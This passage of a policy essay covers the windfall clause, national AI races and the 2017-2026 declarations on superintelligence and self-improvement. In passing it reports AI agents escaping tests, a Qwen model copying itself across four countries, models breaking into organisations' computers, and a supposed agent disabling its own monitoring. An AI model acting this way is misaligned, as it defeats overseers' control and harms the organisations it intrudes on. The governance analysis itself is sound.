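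Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three always choose money when it conflicts with their mission. That is too strong, because OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 after it did badly in alignment tests, according to Reuters, and Anthropic refused terms that the Pentagon wanted, at considerable cost. However, these were decisions to avoid harm, and no company has yet had to decide whether to give away most of the profits from a superintelligence.

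### The windfall clause

Bostrom suggested that companies could make that decision in advance by adopting a windfall clause. A company would pay its shareholders as usual until its annual profits reached a ceiling, perhaps $1 trillion, and divide everything above that evenly among all of humanity. The promise would cost almost nothing, because hardly any company could expect to earn so much.

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, turned the idea into something like an income tax, with brackets based on a company's profits as a share of world output. The company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

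The chipmaker Nvidia illustrates the scale, although it has not signed such a clause and does not develop superintelligence. It reported a quarterly profit of $65.3 billion in November 2026, which would be about $261 billion over a year. That is about 0.22% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. The first $120 billion would be exempt, and 1% of the other $141 billion is $1.4 billion. That is about half a percent of Nvidia's profit, or 17 cents for each person in the world.

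| Annual profit | Share of world output | Owed under the brackets | Owed under Bostrom's $1 trillion ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $261 billion (Nvidia) | 0.22% | $1.4 billion | Nothing |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | $200 billion |
| $5 trillion | 4.2% | $771 billion | $4 trillion |
| $20 trillion | 16.7% | $6.2 trillion | $19 trillion |

Bostrom's version would give humanity far more, but a company that had reached the ceiling would gain nothing by earning more. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to always have a reason to keep earning, but under their brackets the owners of a company that earned a sixth of world output would keep almost $14 trillion a year.

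The paper also estimated the cost of signing early. For a hypothetical company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, the promise had a present cost of about $650 million, only about 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. The paper discounts future costs at 10% a year, so the same promise would be about 17 times as expensive if the windfall were thirty years closer. A tenfold rise in the chance of success would multiply the cost by a further ten. Signing behind Greene's veil of ignorance therefore costs money, and companies close to a windfall have to pay much more than they would have in 2019.

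The legal case for signing weakens in the same way. The paper argues that American directors may promise to give away enormous sums as long as the expected cost looks reasonable when they decide, just as a start-up may give its founder share options that later become worth billions. Directors who thought a windfall was likely would find it harder to argue that the expected cost was reasonable.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better, since elected governments would decide how to spend the money. But a country usually spends its taxes on its own people, while money from the clause could go to people everywhere. The clause also needs only one company's agreement to start. They worry more about evasion. A company could reduce its profits by paying its staff more or buying more chips, and so grow for years without owing anything under the clause. Even with $17 billion of revenue,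 Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

Some people expect superintelligence to create so much wealth that even tiny shares of it would be enough. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* suggests that 0.00001% of output might give everyone an income of $40,000. For 8.2 billion people, that would take an economy about 27 million times as large as today's. Until the economy grows far larger, the size of the share matters a great deal. People would also need more than money, since someone who received $40,000 a year from the owners of a superintelligence would still have no say in what it did.

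### One state's superintelligence

Governments have adopted the language of principle 23 less than companies have. An American executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the administration titled its action plan that July *Winning the Race*. In 2017, six months after the Asilomar conference, China set out to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2025 it also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, but it kept its national programme.

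A national race does not strictly violate the principle, which concerns who benefits rather than who builds. The American order lists "human flourishing" among its aims. But a government that describes AI as a contest has to treat some sharing as a loss. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale by training their own models on the American models' answers. If superintelligence is to belong to everyone, the spread of AI capability from one country to another is partly good. It is also dangerous if it brings the two sides so close that neither dares to slow down.

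The American government has also shown that it can decide who uses a company's models. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two best models in June 2026, the company's trustees, directors and public-benefit purpose made no difference. An American company can therefore keep a promise to serve all of humanity only as far as the government allows.

The Pentagon dispute went further. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that in September two of three appeals judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a court in California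 had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The government had a reasonable point, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a private company's veto over an army would be hard to reconcile with democracy. But neither side was defending the common good of humanity, and even Anthropic's proposed limit on surveillance covered only Americans.

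### Would a democratic lead serve everyone?

People who support an American lead usually argue that some country will be ahead, and that it should be one with elections, courts and a free press. Dario Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first if democracies stopped. Future of Life Institute (2018), discussing a neighbouring principle on sharing benefits, quotes a warning that early access to superior AI could let dictators hold on to power. In a democracy, opponents of the government have some chance of stopping it, as the California ruling showed. A country that is far enough ahead can also spend time on safety without losing its lead.

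There are precedents for sharing as well. The American military built the GPS satellite navigation system, and people worldwide now use it for free. But until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one, and other powers have since built their own systems because they did not want to depend on American goodwill.

The case against is that Americans are only about 4% of humanity, and elections make a government answer to its own citizens, who may vote to keep the gains. Bostrom worried that if one government supervised a superintelligence project, its country might monopolise the benefits, and that even within that country a political elite might take them from everyone else. He also thought that a country falling behind might attack its rival's project in desperation, and that the leading country might strike first because it expected this.

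How much a lead improves safety depends on its length. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. Yet the best downloadable Chinese models are only some months behind the leading American ones. That is not long enough to solve the problems that Amodei hopes to study in an extra year or two, so at present the case for a democratic lead is stronger on who should control superintelligence than on how to make it safe.

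A leading democracy could reassure other countries by committing in advance to share its gains from superintelligence. Bostrom proposed that any state whose output exceeded, say, 90% of the world's should distribute the excess evenly to everyone. That threshold would hardly bind any country, since the American economy would have to grow to about 27 times its current size, with all others unchanged, to reach it. A 40% threshold would be a real commitment, but no government has offered one.

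## What have later declarations demanded that the 2017 text did not?

Endorsing the Asilomar AI Principles has cost governments far less than a promise to share the gains from superintelligence would.

### Did the 2017 principles bind anyone?

The California Legislature endorsed all 23 principles in August 2018. The Future of Life Institute (2018), in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles*, announced that the State Senate had passed the concurrent resolution unanimously. But such a resolution only records the opinion of the two houses. It does not go to the governor and imposes no legal duties.

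A second resolution, in 2023, did not get that far. The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to none on 14 August, and nine days later the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee (California Legislature, *ACR 96*, 2023). Its published history ends there (California Legislature, 2023), so it lapsed when the two-year session closed in 2024. On the day of the referral, the state filed a different AI resolution that both houses had passed. *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (California Legislature, 2023) supported President Biden's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which covers matters such as privacy and algorithmic discrimination but not superintelligence.

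The 2017 signatories had more power over AI than California did. FLI's 2018 announcement lists Demis Hassabis, Jeff Dean and Elon Musk among them. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Dean became Google's chief scientist, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who attended the conference, lead OpenAI and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who also attended, later left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

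The 2017 principles set almost no definite requirements. Principle 22 called for "strict safety and control measures" on self-improving AI, but it didn't define "strict" and nobody checked compliance, so an executive could start a self-improvement programme and still claim to have followed it.

### From strict controls to a prohibition

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI quoted principle 20 in an open letter and complained that the planning it called for was not happening. Unlike in 2017, FLI told particular groups what to do. It asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that could be verified, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused. Musk signed the letter the same month he registered xAI.

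Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. The statement was blunter about the danger than principle 21 but did not require anyone to act. The center later said it had meant to establish a consensus about the risks, whereas FLI had wanted a specific policy on a clear timetable.

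Scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, were the first to turn principle 22 into a prohibition. They proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Principle 22 covers only systems designed to copy or improve themselves, while the Beijing proposal applies to any system that can do so. The small Qwen model that copied itself through four countries in 2026 after a single instruction would arguably violate the proposal, although nobody designed the model to spread.

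The Beijing red line on self-improvement is weaker than it looks, because a company can comply by having staff approve each step of building the next model, however fast the steps come. The scientists also wanted governments to register large training runs, and they proposed international audits of countries' rules, with access to world markets for countries that passed.

In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines moved the main responsibility to governments. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reports that more than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. They asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, with an independent body to enforce them. The organisers left the choice to governments but suggested limits on activities such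 as mass surveillance and, according to CoinGeek, the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The organisers argued that such limits were feasible because companies' safety frameworks already applied some of them. That was a fair point in 2025, but five months later Anthropic removed the strictest consequence from its framework. With less than a month before the deadline, governments have not agreed on any binding red lines.

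FLI's Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025 and gathered over 50,000 signatures within days. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The 2017 principles contain nothing like the requirement for public buy-in. A poll released with the statement found that about two in three American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence at least until it was proven safe. Max Tegmark, who now chairs FLI, has also said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. A person can oppose a race without supporting a ban, so the lower figure is the better guide to public support for a prohibition.

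Neither condition sets a numerical threshold. At Asilomar, FLI required 90% support for each principle. If lifting the prohibition required the same level of support from scientists, and a fifth of them opposed superintelligence on religious or political grounds, the prohibition would never be lifted, however good the safety research became.

### The declarations of autumn 2026

In summer 2026, AI agents broke out of tests, which brought many more politicians into the debate. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three American state laws on frontier AI called these incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

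Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called in a speech for independent checks in place of companies' own reports, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). On 14 September he sent an open letter to governments and AI developers. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) quotes him calling voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". He wanted the countries that host frontier companies to require reports of serious incidents, verify what models can do, and make companies examine their effects on human rights.

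Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, reports that Türk's letter also urged countries to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, until research had made it safe. A limit is weaker than a prohibition, and Türk can't impose either because his office has no power over companies. His argument rests on human rights law, which already gives governments some duty to protect people from what companies do. But of the two countries that matter most, the United States has ratified the main treaty protecting the right to life but not the one on food and health, while China has ratified only the latter.

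A week later, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission issued the text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They had three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for qualified outside evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise.
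- UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The first request is odd because the leaders addressed it to the companies, but testing is mandatory only if somebody can compel it. Testing before release also comes too late to address self-improvement inside a laboratory. The third request goes well beyond the 2017 principles, though the leaders committed only to exploring it.

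Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The next day President Trump told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. The leading companies were more receptive, and Altman and Amodei argued for common testing standards in a briefing to the UN Security Council that week.

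France then organised its own declaration, the Paris Call of 9 November, which companies could sign as well. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. One of the groups, AI Safety Connect, had issued a civil society statement on recursive self-improvement in September. The next day's list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. Google, Meta, the United States and China are on neither, although the American Treasury secretary joined the discussion.

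Only five of the twenty countries behind the September call were among the nine governments. Official copies of the text also differ. In the copy on the Canadian site, participants agreed on the urgency of "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include verification. The difference may be a drafting slip, but it matters because the whole approach depends on verification.

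The companies in Paris committed to disclosing their models' known risks and having a way to shut the models down, "including during training and internal use". The mention of internal use is the most useful part of the declaration, because that is when self-improvement happens. The signers also promised to meet strict safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

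The commitments have large gaps. The signers set no shared limits on risk. Companies have promised to be able to stop an agent, but not to stop it in any particular circumstances, even if it switches off its own monitoring while helping to train a new model. Developers support outside evaluation only "where appropriate" and in keeping with their existing arrangements, so a company can probably comply by carrying on as before. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group that helped to organise the 2025 call for red lines, objected that the declaration lacked teeth.

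On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement against a single company, Anthropic, and by 24 November it had counted over 1,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute lists the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman among the signers, along with co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, had signed the Paris Call alongside Anthropic nine days earlier. The signers want people to curb Anthropic's political influence and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". They mention self-improvement as a reason, but their demand is so general that a company could hardly comply with it and no inspector could check compliance.

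| Text | Who issued it | What triggers action | What it demands | Of whom | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 22, January 2017 | FLI and conference participants | AI designed to improve or copy itself rapidly | "Strict" controls | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | FLI | Training beyond GPT-4 | A stop of at least six months | Laboratories, then governments | Outside experts, for shared safety rules |
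| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | The risk of extinction | Global priority | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Beijing red lines, March 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists | Ability to copy or improve itself without human approval and help | A prohibition | Developers and governments | Governments and international auditors |
| Global Call, September 2025 | Over 200 prominent people | Red lines still to be agreed | A binding agreement by the end of 2026 | Governments | An independent body |
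| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | FLI | Developing superintelligence | A prohibition until scientists and the public agree | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Türk's letter, 14 September 2026 | UN human rights chief | Use of self-improvement | A limit until research makes it safe | Governments and companies | Governments |
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Release of frontier models, and thresholds still to be set | Mandatory tests, and perhaps a new institution | Companies, governments and UN members | Independent evaluators, perhaps the institution |
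| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | Development and use of frontier models | Shared evaluations, means of shutdown and incident reports | The signers | National authorities and independent evaluators |
| Statement against Anthropic, 18 November 2026 | Center for AI Safety | Anthropic's conduct | Less influence for the company | The public | Nobody named |

Demands for verification have become much more specific since 2017, but demands on self-improvement differ by who is making them. Scientists, campaigners and a UN official now want to limit or forbid it, while the governments that could turn a limit into law have left it out. Neither the September call nor the Paris Call mentions self-improvement or superintelligence, though the participants at Asilomar named both when they were still hypothetical. The Paris signers do mention loss of control and growing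 autonomy, which are broad enough to include a self-improving system, but a government can still avoid the subject without breaking its commitments.

### How FLI turned against the companies

In 2017 FLI invited people building AI to California and asked which principles they could all accept. A year later it was proud that research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed them. The 2023 pause letter still asked the laboratories to act first, and governments to step in if they did not.

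After an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Tegmark argued that governments should have turned companies' earlier voluntary commitments into requirements to test new systems and share the results, according to Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*. When Anthropic warned about self-improvement in June 2026, FLI responded in *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks* that the world was approaching "a runaway to superintelligence".

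Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, set out the fullest list of demands on 24 September. He wanted every country to license AI systems before companies develop them and again before release, and to make companies guarantee that the systems are safe and controllable. Companies would be liable for harm, and executives could face criminal charges. Countries would stop developing the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", and bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from their markets. Four days later Mark Brakel, FLI's policy director, welcomed the call by heads of state but said companies could not be trusted to police themselves. He also warned governments not to shield companies from lawsuits in exchange for cooperation.

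FLI was already worried about catastrophe in 2017. The larger change is that it now trusts the companies less, because some of the people it brought together now lead competing companies and a promise to stop proved easy to withdraw. FLI also accuses Anthropic of pitching investors on AI that teaches itself as early as 2023, the same year it warned publicly about the danger of using advanced AI in AI research.

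The drafting method has also changed. At Asilomar, FLI polled its invited attendees, so sceptics could block a sentence. A petition is signed only by people who agree with it, so it can be worded as strongly as its drafters like. The 50,000 signatures of 2025 therefore show that many people wanted a ban, but not what a room of AI researchers would have accepted. The old method also let FLI find out what company leaders would agree to, which will be hard to repeat now that Tegmark has accused Anthropic's executives of being two-faced.

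### The case against a ban

Dean Ball, who helped write America's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, debated the superintelligence statement with Tegmark in late 2025. In Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Ball argued that a ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and that any definition would probably forbid things people want. He imagined a system that had largely solved mathematics, was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning, and was speeding up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it could exist without threatening humanity.

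Parts of that system arrived within about a year. AI has solved some famous problems in mathematics, and it is speeding up research at the companies that build it. A ban based on those abilities would have prevented useful work, which supports Ball. But models also broke into real organisations' computers in 2026, so the same abilities were not as harmless as he suggested, though the damage was small.

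Ball also objected that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. A ban would therefore need an exception for some approved group, which would then have a monopoly. If governments ran the group together, they might form a cartel with more power than any company has today. FLI's statement doesn't address this. Principle 23 at least requires superintelligence to benefit everyone, which a single protected laboratory would be poorly suited to guarantee.

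Tegmark replied that nobody needs to define superintelligence. Governments could list the harms that society won't accept and require companies, like drug makers, to show independent experts that a system is unlikely to cause them. His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly claimed that it affected more than 100,000 American babies. The worldwide total was probably around 10,000. The real history supports his argument better, because an official at the American drug regulator kept the number of American cases low by refusing to approve the drug.

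Ball answered that regulators don't ask companies to prove that nothing will go wrong. An aircraft maker, for example, has to show that its turbine blades meet a known standard. Tegmark agreed, and said that a safety case should give numbers, such as the average flying hours between failures. Engineers know what to test in a turbine because they know how metal cracks, but nobody has a comparable list of tests for an AI system that designs its successors. If companies must prove they can control such a system and nobody knows how, Tegmark's safety standard would effectively ban that kind of AI until the science improved.

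When the host asked how likely AI was to cause doom, Ball answered 0.01%. He later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he does not take the concept seriously. If doom means everyone dying, a 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of planning under principle 21, since it ties planning to expected impact. That would not by itself justify a ban, because a ban also harms people if it delays medicines or scientific discoveries. A person could accept Ball's estimate and still support most of the Paris Call.

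Ball also complained that the signers hadn't explained how a prohibition would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus can come first and motivate people to work out the details. Aguirre's list is some evidence for Alexander's view, since it gives governments four fairly concrete things to do. But it doesn't define recursive self-improvement, so a legislature would have to decide whether a ban covered a programmer who asks a chatbot to speed up a training script.

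Ball's doubts about international cooperation have held up well so far. The head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the superintelligence statement, so support for a prohibition isn't confined to the West. But his government has signed neither of the autumn declarations, and the American president has rejected the idea outright. In June Anthropic argued that one laboratory could pause immediately but would accomplish much less, because its pause would change who is in front without giving anyone time to agree on rules. Dawn reports that the company thought a meaningful pause needed several well-resourced laboratories, rules for starting and ending it, and somebody to oversee it. This is a reason to want a law, but it is also a convenient position for a company that does not want to stop.

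An agreement between rivals would need inspection, and Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify a deal between China and the United States. Such hardware might record how much computing a data centre did without revealing the model itself. It would have been suitable for verifying the pause proposed in 2023, because training a model larger than GPT-4 takes thousands of chips running together for weeks. Self-improvement is harder to detect because much of it consists of agents writing code and running small experiments, and from outside, a chip doing that looks much like one doing work for a bank. Inspectors would have to see what the agents were working on. METR had some of that access at Anthropic, but the American and Chinese governments have shown no sign of granting it to each other's inspectors.
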